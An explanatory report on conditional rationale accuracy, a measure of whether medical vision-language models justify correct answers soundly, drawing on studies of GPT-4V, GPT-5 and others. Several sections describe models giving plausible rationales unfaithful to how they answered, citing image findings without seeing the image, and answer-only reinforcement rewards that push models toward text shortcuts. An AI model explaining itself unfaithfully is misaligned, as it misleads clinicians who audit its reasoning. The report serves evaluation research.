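# Conditional rationale accuracy: measuring whether medical vision-language models give correct explanations for their correct answers

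## What conditional rationale accuracy measures

Conditional rationale accuracy (CRA) is a score for AI models that answer questions about medical images and justify their answers in writing. It is the share of a model's correct answers that come with a correct justification. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and physicians find the justification sound for 60 of those 80, its CRA is 75%.

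Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and produce text. Some are general-purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-4V, while others, such as Google's MedGemma, had additional training on medical data. Researchers often test them by visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, sometimes with a few lines of case history.

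In many of these tests the answer is one option from a fixed list, so a program can mark it by comparing letters. The resulting score is answer accuracy, which *A Survey of Medical Vision-and-Language Applications and Their Techniques* (2024) defines as the number of correct responses divided by the total number of questions. Marking answers this way costs almost nothing and needs no physician. However, a correct answer earns the same point whether the model reached it by sound diagnosis, by misreading the image or by guessing, and with five options a random guess is correct one time in five.

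A VLM can also produce a rationale, the written justification for its answer. Most AI in mammography today assists a human reader, typically as the second of two. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, argue that a system replacing both readers must instead supply an assessment together with reasoning that a clinician can audit. They note that at least one AI system is already certified to triage low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. If rationales are often wrong even when the answers are right, they will mislead the clinicians who audit them, and answer accuracy will not reveal the problem.

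### Four kinds of case

To compute CRA, an evaluator marks every case twice. The answer gets a mark against the reference answer, as usual. The rationale gets a separate mark from a judge, who may be a physician but may also be a rule-based program or another language model. Every case then falls into one of four cells:

| | Rationale correct | Rationale incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | A | B |
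| **Answer incorrect** | C | D |

Writing A, B, C and D for the number of cases in each cell, and N for the total, the three basic scores are:

- Answer accuracy = (A + B) / N
- CRA = P(rationale correct | answer correct) = A / (A + B)
- Joint accuracy = A / N = answer accuracy × CRA

The vertical bar in the second line means "given that". CRA is conditioned on a correct answer, so it excludes cells C and D. Answer accuracy counts every case in cell B as a success, so it doesn't show how often a correct answer comes with a wrong explanation.

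Nam and colleagues sorted mammography cases into these cells for four VLMs. One task was to assign a category on BI-RADS, the standard 0-to-6 scale for reporting mammograms. A 0 means the exam is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging, and a 1 means the exam is negative. For MedGemma-4B, the reported accuracies imply roughly 34 cases in a hundred in cell A, 8 in B, 2 in C and 56 in D, so answer accuracy is about 42% and CRA is about 80%.

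CRA conditions on the answer being correct, which nobody at the bedside knows yet, so it is a score for evaluators, who have the answer key. A clinician who checks a rationale and then has to decide whether to accept the answer needs a different quantity, the chance that an answer is right when its rationale is sound. That chance is A / (A + C), which is about 95% here, compared with a CRA of 80%.

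CRA can also be high for a model that rarely answers correctly. InternVL3-8B, a general-purpose model in the same study, gave the right BI-RADS category in about 8% of the cases with a readable explanation. Always naming the most common category would have scored 59.4% on the full set. But in almost all the cases InternVL3-8B got right, its explanation also pointed to the right category, so its CRA on this measure is close to 100%. Its joint accuracy is low, because joint accuracy cannot exceed answer accuracy.

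Joint accuracy, by contrast, doesn't show how often a model's correct answers come with bad explanations. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 cases, and each gives both a correct answer and a correct explanation in 54 of them (cell A). The first model answers 90 cases correctly, so its CRA is 60%. The second answers only 60 correctly, so its CRA is 90%. Both have a joint accuracy of 54%, although 40% of the first model's correct answers have bad explanations, compared with 10% of the second's. An evaluator who reports both answer accuracy and CRA doesn't need to report joint accuracy separately, since it is their product.

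Conditional rationale accuracy depends on what the judge counts as a correct rationale. Nam and colleagues used a program that extracts the category named or implied in the explanation and compares it with the reference label. They show what such a program can miss with an exam whose reference category was 0. InternVL3-8B correctly answered 0 but described the breast as normal with no abnormalities, which describes category 1. MedGemma-4B also read the exam as normal, but it gave the answer that matches a normal exam, 1, and was marked wrong. The program counted InternVL3-8B's explanation as agreeing with its answer. A radiologist judging whether the explanation is true of the image and supports the answer would put the case in cell B.

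This report uses that stricter sense, in which a rationale is correct if what it says is true of the image and of medicine, and supports the answer. By this standard the near-100% figure for InternVL3-8B is too high, and Nam and colleagues themselves report that the findings the models described often did not justify the category they assigned.

### A correct rationale may still be unfaithful

A rationale can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Following a standard definition from language research, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process.

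Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and also shows the tube that a surgeon has already inserted to let the air out. A VLM answers "pneumothorax" and writes that a thin line marks the edge of the lung, with no lung markings beyond it. The rationale is correct, because the line is there and is the textbook sign. But the model may have relied on the tube alone, and would then have given the same answer with the line erased. In that case the rationale is unfaithful, and the model may well miss the next pneumothorax in an untreated patient, who has no tube. The tube is a shortcut, a cue other than the intended finding that is enough to pick the right option. If the model had written "there is a chest tube, so this is a pneumothorax", the rationale would have been faithful but medically poor, since surgeons also use chest tubes to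 drain fluid.

A radiologist can judge whether a rationale is correct by checking it against the image, but she can't judge whether it is faithful that way, because the text could be the same whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. When Nam and colleagues shuffled the answer options and added a few filler options without changing the mammogram, MedGemma-4B changed 77% of its BI-RADS answers and InternVL3-8B changed 57%. The layout of the options evidently influenced those answers, so an explanation that mentions only breast tissue is incomplete.

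*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of visual grounding in medical models, examines the same problem by changing the image. The models made claims about what the image showed in 68–74% of their responses. One model, trained using reinforcement learning with images, gave the same answer whatever the image in an average of 60.9% of the responses that contained such claims. If the answer stays the same when the image changes, the model's description of the image did not determine the answer, even if the description was accurate.

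CRA measures only whether explanations are correct, so a high score does not prove that the model reached its answers the way it describes. Correct answers may not be luck even when CRA is low, because a model might identify the right finding, answer correctly, and then describe it incorrectly. Nam and colleagues say they cannot tell whether an explanation reflects the decision process or is a rationalization after the fact.

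Nam and colleagues argue that correctness is worth measuring because a clinician would plausibly act on an explanation whatever its origin, which makes an invalid explanation a practical problem in its own right. For example, a false statement about a scan can send a reader looking for a lesion that does not exist. This argument seems right for the case in front of the clinician. But people are also tempted to infer from a run of good explanations how the model will do on unfamiliar patients, and that inference requires the explanations to be faithful.

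### The same quantity under other names

"Conditional rationale accuracy" is not an established term. Researchers report this quantity, or similar ones, under various names, and the differences between these quantities matter when comparing results.

Computer vision researchers studied this idea before medical researchers did, mostly in its joint form. *Doubly Right Object Recognition* proposed a benchmark on which a model scores only if it gives both the right label and the right rationale, and found that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, often gave incorrect rationales for its labels. Li, Ma and Peng (2024) call the same target "double-correct predictions". Wang, Li and colleagues later studied how fine-tuning affects "prediction rationality", meaning that a prediction is correct and rests on valid evidence. Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (not the medical study of the same title),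 offers two metrics for it, Prediction Trustworthiness and Inference Reliability.

Medical studies more often condition on the correct answer, but the conditions differ. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on images of unusual anatomy by asking them to classify each image as typical or atypical. It reports "explanation accuracy" only for true positives, the atypical images that the model classified as atypical, so it measures CRA on half of the test set. Most of the models also classified the majority of typical images as atypical, so "atypical" was close to being their default answer. A model with this default gets nearly all the atypical images right even if it hasn't noticed the abnormality. Most models did not give the actual anatomical condition as their justification, which is what one would expect if their correct answers came from the default.

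Another variant checks the model's reasons for rejecting the wrong options. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models on the Spanish entrance exam for specialist medical training and measured the share of correct answers for which the model had dismissed at least one wrong option for a wrong reason. The share ranged from 13% to 38% across four models. One minus that share resembles a CRA, but an unusual and demanding one, because a model can correctly explain why the right option is right and still fail for giving a wrong reason to reject another.

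*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) splits rationales into steps and checks each for factual accuracy. On a 100-case subset, 274 of the 337 steps (81.3%) that Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote in correctly answered cases were factual, compared with 236 of 444 (53.2%) in the cases it got wrong. These percentages can't be converted into CRA because they don't show how the errors are distributed across cases. If a correct rationale must be free of errors, the 63 non-factual steps in correctly answered cases would make many more rationales incorrect if they were spread over many cases than if they were concentrated in a few. The study also marks some steps as critical. In the correctly answered cases, 100 of the 103 critical steps (97.1%) were factual, so the accuracy reported for the same answers depends on whether all errors count or only those in critical steps.

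### The GPT-4V image-quiz study

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, published in July 2024, is the medical study that did most to quantify the problem. Several groups had reported that GPT-4V, then OpenAI's model for images and text, matched or beat medical students and even physicians on multiple-choice questions. In the study, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) objected that a correct final choice does not guarantee an accurate rationale, so they graded the rationales as well.

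Their questions came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, an online quiz that presents real clinical images with a short text about the patient's symptoms and asks the user to choose the correct diagnosis (NIH, 2024). Jin and colleagues used the 207 most recent questions, published between January 2020 and February 2024. Each had one correct answer and an official explanation from the journal, which the graders would need. The questions are not easy. Between 28% and 88% of the journal's users answered correctly, depending on the question, and BiomedCLIP, an earlier and much smaller medical image-text model, scored 25.1%, compared with 20% for guessing.

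The prompt asked GPT-4V for three sections under fixed headings:

1. "Image comprehension", a description of the image.
2. "Recall of medical knowledge", for relevant facts that the question does not mention.
3. "Step-by-step reasoning", which had to build on the other two sections and end in an answer.

The fixed headings let a grader see which capability had failed when something was wrong. The researchers ran each question in its own chat session and copied the response by hand. They asked the model the first 100 questions in October 2023 and the other 107 in March 2024.

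Nine physicians took part, one for each specialty. The largest specialties were dermatology and a residual "other internal medicine" group, with 34 questions each. Each physician first answered the questions in their own field from memory, then answered them again using the internet and other references. Then, with the official answer and explanation available, the physician marked each of GPT-4V's three sections as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and had to give reasons for any mark other than correct.

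Under the grading guide, a correct image description identifies all the key visual elements that bear on the question. A partially correct one identifies most of them but may miss minor details or contain small inaccuracies that do not change the overall interpretation. An incorrect one misses key elements, misinterprets the image or describes things that are not in it. The guide defines the marks for the knowledge section in parallel terms. Reasoning is partially correct if it skips steps, makes unsupported assumptions or has minor logical flaws, and incorrect if it is so flawed that it leads to a wrong conclusion.

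Judged on answers alone, GPT-4V got 81.6% of the questions right (95% confidence interval 75.7–86.7%), which was not significantly different from the 77.8% scored by physicians without references. A senior medical student scored 61.4%. Physicians with references scored 95.2% and were significantly better than the model on the hardest third of the questions. GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that physicians missed without references. Later models have scored higher on this quiz. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* reports 89.0% for Claude 3.7 and 88.6% for GPT-4o on a set of 272 cases, with diagnostic accuracy as its main outcome.

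Of the rationales GPT-4V gave for its correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one of the three sections: 27.2% in the image description, 8.9% in the medical knowledge and 12.4% in the reasoning.

GPT-4V sometimes reached the correct answer with a flawed explanation. In one case it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis and cited several pieces of evidence, but misread the photographs, failing to recognise that two skin lesions shown from different angles came from the same disease. According to NIH, the angles made the lesions appear to differ in colour and shape, but a physician would easily have recognised the connection. In another case the model answered correctly but gave no sound reason for excluding the Argyll Robertson pupil, a condition that shares a key sign with the correct answer (the pupils respond to near focus but not to light) and has a quite different cause. A grader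 could overlook this gap in the reasoning while agreeing with every sentence in the explanation.

#### Working out the score

Jin and colleagues do not use the term CRA. They report percentages, but the counts are easy to reconstruct because each percentage below matches only one whole number of cases.

| | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 207 | |
| Correct answers | 169 | 81.6% of all questions |
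| Correct answers with a flawed image description | 46 | 27.2% of correct answers |
| Correct answers with flawed medical knowledge | 15 | 8.9% of correct answers |
| Correct answers with flawed reasoning | 21 | 12.4% of correct answers |
| Correct answers with at least one flaw | 60 | 35.5% of correct answers |
| Correct answers with no flaw | 109 | 64.5% of correct answers |

So cell A holds 109 cases and cell B holds 60. CRA is 109/169, or 64.5%, and joint accuracy is 109/207, or 52.7%. GPT-4V's headline accuracy was about four in five, but it gave a correct answer with a flawless explanation in only slightly more than half of all cases.

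The counts for the three kinds of flaw add up to 82 across 60 flawed cases, so between 11 and 22 cases had flaws in more than one section. Misreading the image was by far the most common problem, affecting 46 of the 60 flawed cases.

Jin and colleagues report that the knowledge section was flawed in 11.6% to 13.0% of cases at each of three difficulty levels. With 69 questions per level, that is eight or nine cases at each and 25 or 26 overall. Fifteen of those accompanied correct answers, which leaves 10 or 11 among the 38 wrong answers, or 26% to 29%. Flawed knowledge was therefore about three times as common when the answer was wrong. This is reassuring in one respect, since it suggests that the grades track something connected to getting the answer right. It also shows why reports of CRA need to state that it covers only correct answers. A rationale score over all cases mixes the two groups,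 so it would shift with answer accuracy even if the explanations behind correct answers stayed equally good.

#### Whether "flawed" includes "partially correct"

The physicians used three grades, but the results classify each section as either accurate or flawed. The article does not state which category includes sections graded "partially correct", and the score depends on this choice.

"Flawed" most likely covers both "partially correct" and "incorrect". The guide says incorrect reasoning has to lead to an incorrect conclusion, yet 21 of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. If the physicians followed the guide to the letter, none of those 21 sections can have been "incorrect", so "partially correct" must have counted as a flaw. *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives flawed and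 accurate shares across difficulty levels that add up to 100%, leaving no third category. The highest flawed share is 29.4% and the lowest accurate share 70.6%, while the lowest flawed share is 12.1% and the highest accurate share 87.9%. These figures don't prove which side the partial grades fell on, but together with the guide's wording they make the strict reading fairly safe.

On that reading, 64.5% is a strict CRA, under which a rationale fails if it misses one minor detail. A lenient CRA, which lets "partially correct" sections pass, would be higher, but the published percentages aren't enough to calculate it. If half of the 60 flawed cases contained nothing worse than a partially correct section, the lenient CRA would be 139/169, or 82.2%. If all 60 did, it would be 100%.

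Alternatively, "flawed" may have meant only "incorrect". Then 64.5% would be the lenient score, and the strict score would be lower because some of the 109 cases counted as unflawed would contain partially correct sections. The finding would also be much more alarming, since more than a third of correct answers would have had an incorrect explanation rather than just an imperfect one. People who cite the 35.5% figure rarely say which they mean.

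#### How far the grades can be trusted

The main analysis uses only one physician's grades for each case. To check how much the grades depended on the grader, Jin and colleagues had additional internists grade the 34 internal medicine cases. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.470 for image comprehension, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning, which they describe as moderate to substantial agreement.

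Image comprehension accounts for most of the flaws and is also the section physicians agreed on least. With another grader, some of the 46 flawed image descriptions would presumably have passed, and some that passed would have failed. Kappa measures how often two graders disagree but not which of them is stricter, so it can't be used to tell whether CRA would go up or down on balance.

Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found more hidden flaws in GPT-4V's rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Jin and colleagues suggest that physicians who can answer a question may also be better at spotting a flawed rationale for it. If so, the weaker graders missed some flaws, and the true CRA is below 64.5%. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only nine data points and each one confounds a physician with a specialty.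 Perhaps GPT-4V gives worse explanations in the fields where specialists find the quiz easy.

The researchers list other limits. The quiz may over-represent certain specialties, such as dermatology. A different way of prompting might have produced better rationales. Every question came with options and a single correct answer, whereas clinicians routinely see patients without a list of options, and several diagnoses may be possible, each needing its own evidence for and against. Nobody graded the physicians' rationales, which seriously limits how the 64.5% score can be interpreted, because there is no human score to compare it with. A tired specialist who picks the right option might also describe the image carelessly, but the researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

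An earlier version of the study covered 100 questions. GPT-4V answered 88 correctly, and 27.3% of those answers (24) had flawed rationales, for a CRA of 64/88, or 72.7%. The model's lead over physicians (88% against 77%) was statistically significant in that version, but not after the set grew to 207 questions. If the first 100 gradings carried over unchanged, GPT-4V answered 81 of the 107 added questions correctly, 36 of them with flawed rationales, for a CRA of 55.6%. The added questions included both older and newer quiz items and a different mix of specialties, and the researchers put them to the model five months later, so the data don't isolate the cause of the drop. Still, a 17-point gap between the two sets of questions, with the same model name, prompt and grading scheme, is a reason not to treat 64.5% as a fixed property of GPT-4V.

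In 46 cases, the model misdescribed the image but still chose the right diagnosis. Some of these errors were probably harmless, such as a miscounted scan. For the rest, Jin and colleagues point to the multiple-choice format, in which a model can pick the correct option without understanding everything relevant to the question. The quiz also supplies a written case history, which may narrow the possible diagnoses considerably even without the image.

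## Choosing cases that cannot be answered without the image

In the quiz that GPT-4V took, the case history alone often gives enough information to answer the question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 questions from the same quiz. It scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them.

A model that answers from the history still has to explain what the image shows, and if the explanation is wrong, the case is counted in cell B (correct answer, incorrect rationale). A low CRA can therefore occur because the model is bad at describing findings it relied on, or because the test has many questions it could answer without the image. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator has to find out which cases need the image.

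### Routes that bypass the image

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets, including the *New England Journal* quiz and a similar series from the journal *JAMA*. They ran 13 configurations of openly available models on four versions of the questions:

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
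| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Taking away the image cost the models less than 9 points, while taking away the question text cost them almost 19.

The options alone can reveal the answer because question writers sometimes make the correct option longer or more specific than the others. Wang and colleagues trained a simple model to guess the answer from the options, some measurements of their wording and the name of the dataset. It beat chance on all six datasets, scoring 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where chance was 20%, and 51.7% on the *JAMA* questions, where chance was 25%.

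That result shows that the clues exist, but a VLM may not use them. To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model edit the options slightly to remove a suspected clue, without changing the image, the question or the correct answer. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version. After the edit, accuracy fell by 6.6 points in 306 questions where the correct option had stood out by its length. It fell by 3.5 points in 101 questions where words such as "never" or "only" had made a wrong option implausible, and by 4.8 points in another 101 where only the correct option had contained a phrase about location, direction or a similar detail.

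The edits might simply have made the questions harder. In the length experiment, the models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, as one would expect if they had been using length to rule out the edited options before the change. But adding detail to a wrong option may also make it more medically plausible, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude this.

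Unlike the other ways to answer without the image, using the case history is often good medicine. A fever and a cough that brings up phlegm suggest pneumonia before anyone looks at an X-ray. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, describe a question about a 73-year-old man with a rough, brown, clearly bordered skin lesion 3 cm across and several similar ones elsewhere. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, without seeing the photographs. In its justification, it cited small cysts and blackhead-like openings, which are visible under magnification. Felizzi and colleagues list both features among those shown in the photographs, but not among the details given in the text. Unless the question mentioned them elsewhere, the model supplied them from what it had learned about the disease.

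Common associations also let a model answer without the image, and they require even less text. If most questions that mention a certain symptom have the same answer, a model can learn the pairing without learning anything about images. A model may also have memorised some of the questions in training, because many of them are publicly available online, as Gu and colleagues point out.

The image itself can also contain clues, such as an arrow pointing at the lesion or a caption naming the disease. Wang and colleagues screened 13,940 images and found drawn marks or overlays in 4,970 and leftover text in 5,645. Very little of this text gave the answer away, and they identified only 65 high-risk cases. Marks mattered more, at least for some models. Erasing them from 200 images lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and by 3.2 and 3.8 points for two Qwen3.5 models. Other models often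 mentioned the marks in their rationales but lost almost no accuracy when the marks were erased, so a mention doesn't show that the model depended on the mark.

Medical devices, such as the chest tube in the pneumothorax example, were rarely shortcuts in these datasets. From 1,347 candidates, Wang and colleagues confirmed 9 cases in which a device or other treatment material was a shortcut, with 48 more borderline. They also stress that the same object can be a shortcut in one question and the intended finding in another. For example, the chest tube is the intended finding if the question asks what device the X-ray shows.

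### Lucky guesses

Some correct answers are just luck. Suppose that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of five options at random, and that it gets 60% of the questions right. If it knows a share k of the answers, it guesses on the rest and gets a fifth of those right:

k + (1 − k) / 5 = 0.60

Solving this gives k = 0.50. The model can answer 50% of the questions without guessing. It guesses on the other 50% and gets 10% of all the questions right that way, so 10 of every 60 correct answers, or one in six, are lucky guesses.

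A quicker calculation gives the same number. Random guesses fall equally on all five options, so every lucky guess should come with four unlucky ones. If 40% of all answers are wrong, another 10% should therefore be correct by luck. With m options and an accuracy of a, the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses is (1 − a) / ((m − 1) × a).

| Accuracy | Luck among correct answers, five options | Luck among correct answers, two options |
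|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 10.7% | 42.9% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 11.1% |

A model that guesses an answer has no sound reason for it, so its rationale will usually be wrong. If all lucky guesses had incorrect rationales and all other correct answers had correct ones, a model with 60% accuracy would have a CRA of 83% on five-option questions and 33% on yes/no questions. The difference would come entirely from the larger share of lucky guesses among the correct yes/no answers. This is a good reason to avoid yes/no questions when measuring CRA, and to be wary of CRA for models that score only a little above chance.

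Luck of this kind was a minor factor for GPT-4V. In the study by Jin and colleagues, it gave 38 wrong answers, which implies 9 or 10 lucky ones, while 60 of its correct answers had flawed rationales. Even if every lucky answer had a flawed rationale, luck would explain only about a sixth of the 60.

However, models probably don't guess evenly across the options. A model that rules out three options and guesses between the other two will, on average, get one lucky answer for every wrong one, so GPT-4V's 38 wrong answers would imply about 38 lucky ones. But if one wrong option is especially plausible, most guesses will land there and few will be lucky. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide to how large the problem could be.

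### Taking the image away

The averages in the audit mix questions that need the image with questions that don't. Gu and colleagues tried to isolate those that need it by selecting 175 questions from the quiz that, in clinicians' view, required the image and had no clues in the text. Often the text was little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
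| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI-o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |

Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 questions correctly (37.7%) and 109 incorrectly. By the calculation above, 109 wrong answers imply about 27 lucky guesses. GPT-5 therefore answered roughly 39 questions, more than a fifth of the set, correctly without guessing, even though clinicians had judged the image necessary.

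Gu and colleagues investigated how models answer without the image by replacing the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20.0%, exactly chance, once all four had been replaced. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, since most of the wrong options were now easy to dismiss. The fall to chance suggests that the model had been using the original options as a set, because if it had memorised the published answers, it should still have recognised them among unrelated options. For instance, question writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the option that has most in common with the others may be more likely to be correct. Gu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they conclude that the models relied on learned associations between questions and options.

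Another of their tests is less convincing. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the image from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they take as a sign that the model relied on the options' positions. With the image, reordering raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they say may be chance variation. The changes amount to 10 and 8 questions out of 175, and either could be noise.

The study by Felizzi and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose image-dependent cases by reading them. They picked 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors that explicitly required interpreting an image, then ran four models ten times each, both with the real images and with a blank placeholder.

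| Model | Real image | Blank placeholder | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 points |

Three of the four models lost less than 9 points on questions that the researchers had chosen because answering them required the image. With 60 questions, the confidence intervals are wide (69.7–89.3% for GPT-5-mini with the placeholder), but accuracy near 80% is far above what guessing would produce.

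Felizzi and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the model with the strongest visual grounding, but they also report that its score fell without images largely because it refused to answer. Gu and colleagues saw the same behaviour on their 175 questions, where GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, far below chance. On the *JAMA* questions, where the text gives more information, it lost only one point without the images. Refusing is sensible when the image is missing, but it doesn't show that the model uses the image when it has one, so evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

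The rationales models gave when shown blank placeholders are perhaps the most worrying result. In one Italian question, the image is an electrocardiogram (ECG) showing complete heart block, in which the heart's upper and lower chambers beat independently. Without the ECG, GPT-5-mini still chose the right answer and described a slow heartbeat in which the upper chambers beat faster than the lower ones. A physician would expect to read roughly this in a correct rationale, and a judge would probably have accepted it if the real ECG had been shown. So cases that a model can solve from text fill cell B with bad rationales, and they can also put rationales in cell A that happen to be true because the disease usually looks that way.

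The figures above come from the 2025 preprint of the study by Gu and colleagues, a later version of which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. That is a fair reason not to quote the scores as a description of current models, but a weaker reason to dismiss the finding. The tests also show whether the questions can be answered without the image, and a model that knows more medicine should be better at working out an answer from the history. Wang and colleagues used newer models in their audit, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, and found that many of the questions could still be answered from the question text and options alone.

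### Swapping the image

A model given a blank placeholder may refuse to answer because the image is blank, or may rely on the text in a way that it wouldn't with a real image. Swapping in a different real image avoids this.

Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 quiz questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But the models still picked the answer that matched the new image about half the time, which they could hardly have done without using it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. Any history in the question was also written for the original disease, so a careful physician might hesitate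 too.

*Beyond Accuracy*, the study of visual grounding discussed earlier, turned the comparison into a set of scores. It covers 400 questions, 100 from each of four datasets, and each model answered every question with the real image, with a plain grey one and with a random image from the same dataset. The main scores are:

- Visual reliance score: accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the swapped image.
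- Blank drop: accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the grey image.
- Image sensitivity: the share of questions on which the answer changes when the image is swapped.
- Hallucinated visual reasoning rate: the share of all responses in which the rationale makes a new claim about the image and the answer stays the same after the swap.

For the last score, a program looks for wording such as "shows", "upper" or "irregular" and ignores phrases that repeat the question. It doesn't check whether the claim is true, so the score's name overstates what it measures.

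An unchanged answer isn't always a fault either. One question asks whether the liver in an abdominal CT scan is normal. If that scan were swapped for one from another patient with a normal liver, a model that examined both carefully would say "yes" twice. With random swaps, even a perfect reader would have an image sensitivity below 100%, so the score is more useful for comparing models on the same questions than as an absolute measure. In the published example, the swapped image was a chest X-ray. One model replied that a chest X-ray is the wrong kind of image for judging the liver and declined to call it normal. The clear failure was another model's response, which made the same observation but then described a liver of normal size and shape and kept the original answer.

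Visual reliance and image sensitivity can also move in opposite directions. On VQA-RAD, a radiology dataset, one model had a higher visual reliance score than the version it was trained from (17 points against 9) but lower image sensitivity (29% against 43%). This is possible because the visual reliance score is a net figure. If swapping the images for 100 questions turns 20 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, the score is 5 points, although at least 35 answers changed. Reporting both scores avoids mistaking one for the other.

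### Training that rewards only the answer

*Beyond Accuracy* used three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM. The first was the original model. The other two were trained further with reinforcement learning, one on about 23,000 medical questions without images and the other on questions with images. In both cases the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

Such a reward could weaken the model's use of images. If the text of a question makes one answer likely, choosing that answer earns the full reward whether or not the model used the image. Training then reinforces whichever method most easily produces correct answers, and text patterns may be easier to learn than the appearance of a tumour.

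In a follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran the same three models with no image. The last column of the table comes from that study and the others from *Beyond Accuracy*.

| Version | Accuracy | Image sensitivity | Visual reliance score | Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | Accuracy with no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 48.2% | 12.7 points | 38% | 34.5% |
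| Trained on text questions | 56.2% | 50.0% | 10.5 points | 40% | 47.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 39.8% | 10.0 points | 43% | 54.8% |

The model trained on image questions had the highest accuracy and the lowest image sensitivity. Having the image improved its accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 22 points for the original model. Most of what it learned in training evidently worked just as well without the image. This is clearest on PMC-VQA, the dataset that supplied its training questions, where training raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the real image and from 29% to 48% with a plain grey image.

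Training may not have improved accuracy, because the follow-up's gain of 2.3 points over the original model was not statistically significant. The results are better evidence that training changed how the model reached its answers than that it helped the model answer more questions correctly. Answer-only rewards also did not always reduce image sensitivity, since the model trained on text questions changed its answers slightly more often than the original did. Both studies tested one small model family, with only 100 questions from each dataset.

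The two papers define image sensitivity differently. *Beyond Accuracy* uses the share of answers that change, and the follow-up uses the share that stay the same, so 39.8% in one paper corresponds to 60.3% in the other. The follow-up also describes the "shuffled" condition as scrambling patches of the original image, but the liver example in *Beyond Accuracy* clearly uses a different image. The two papers report matching accuracies for this condition, so the researchers probably swapped images, though the papers don't give enough detail to be sure.

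If the reward is the problem, changing it might help. Zafar and colleagues trained a model called CORAL with an extra reward for changing its answer when the original image was replaced by a look-alike with a different correct answer. Its accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's, a significant gain. But it gave the same answer to about 70% of questions when the image was shuffled, more than any other model they tested, which they report as an unfavourable result. In *MedLVR*, Xi, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept a reward for correct answers but first trained the model's internal states to resemble the part of the image that an expert had marked as relevant. The average score on five outside datasets rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. This gain is encouraging, but better use of the text would also raise accuracy, so tests with missing or swapped images are needed to show where the gain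 came from.

### Screening the cases

An evaluator who wants to measure CRA on cases that need the image can combine these tests:

1. Run every case as intended, with the image, the question and the options.
2. Run it without the image, and record refusals separately.
3. Run it with the options only.
4. Run it with a swapped image of the same type, such as another chest X-ray, chosen so that a different option is correct. The case counts as still solved if the model keeps choosing the original answer.
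5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times with the options in a new order each time.
6. Exclude the cases that models still solve, or report CRA for them separately.

Repeating each step reduces the number of good cases lost to lucky guesses. On a five-option question that truly needs the image, a model guessing at random has a 20% chance of being right in each run. If a single correct answer in any of steps 2 to 4 were enough to exclude a case, guessing alone would remove about 49% of the good cases. If exclusion instead requires at least three correct answers in five runs, guessing removes only about 6% per step. Repeats won't help if a model keeps choosing the same option for no good reason, but screening with several different models reduces that risk. Using a shared group of screening models also gives every model under test the same set of cases, which wouldn't happen if each model's cases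 were chosen based on its own failures.

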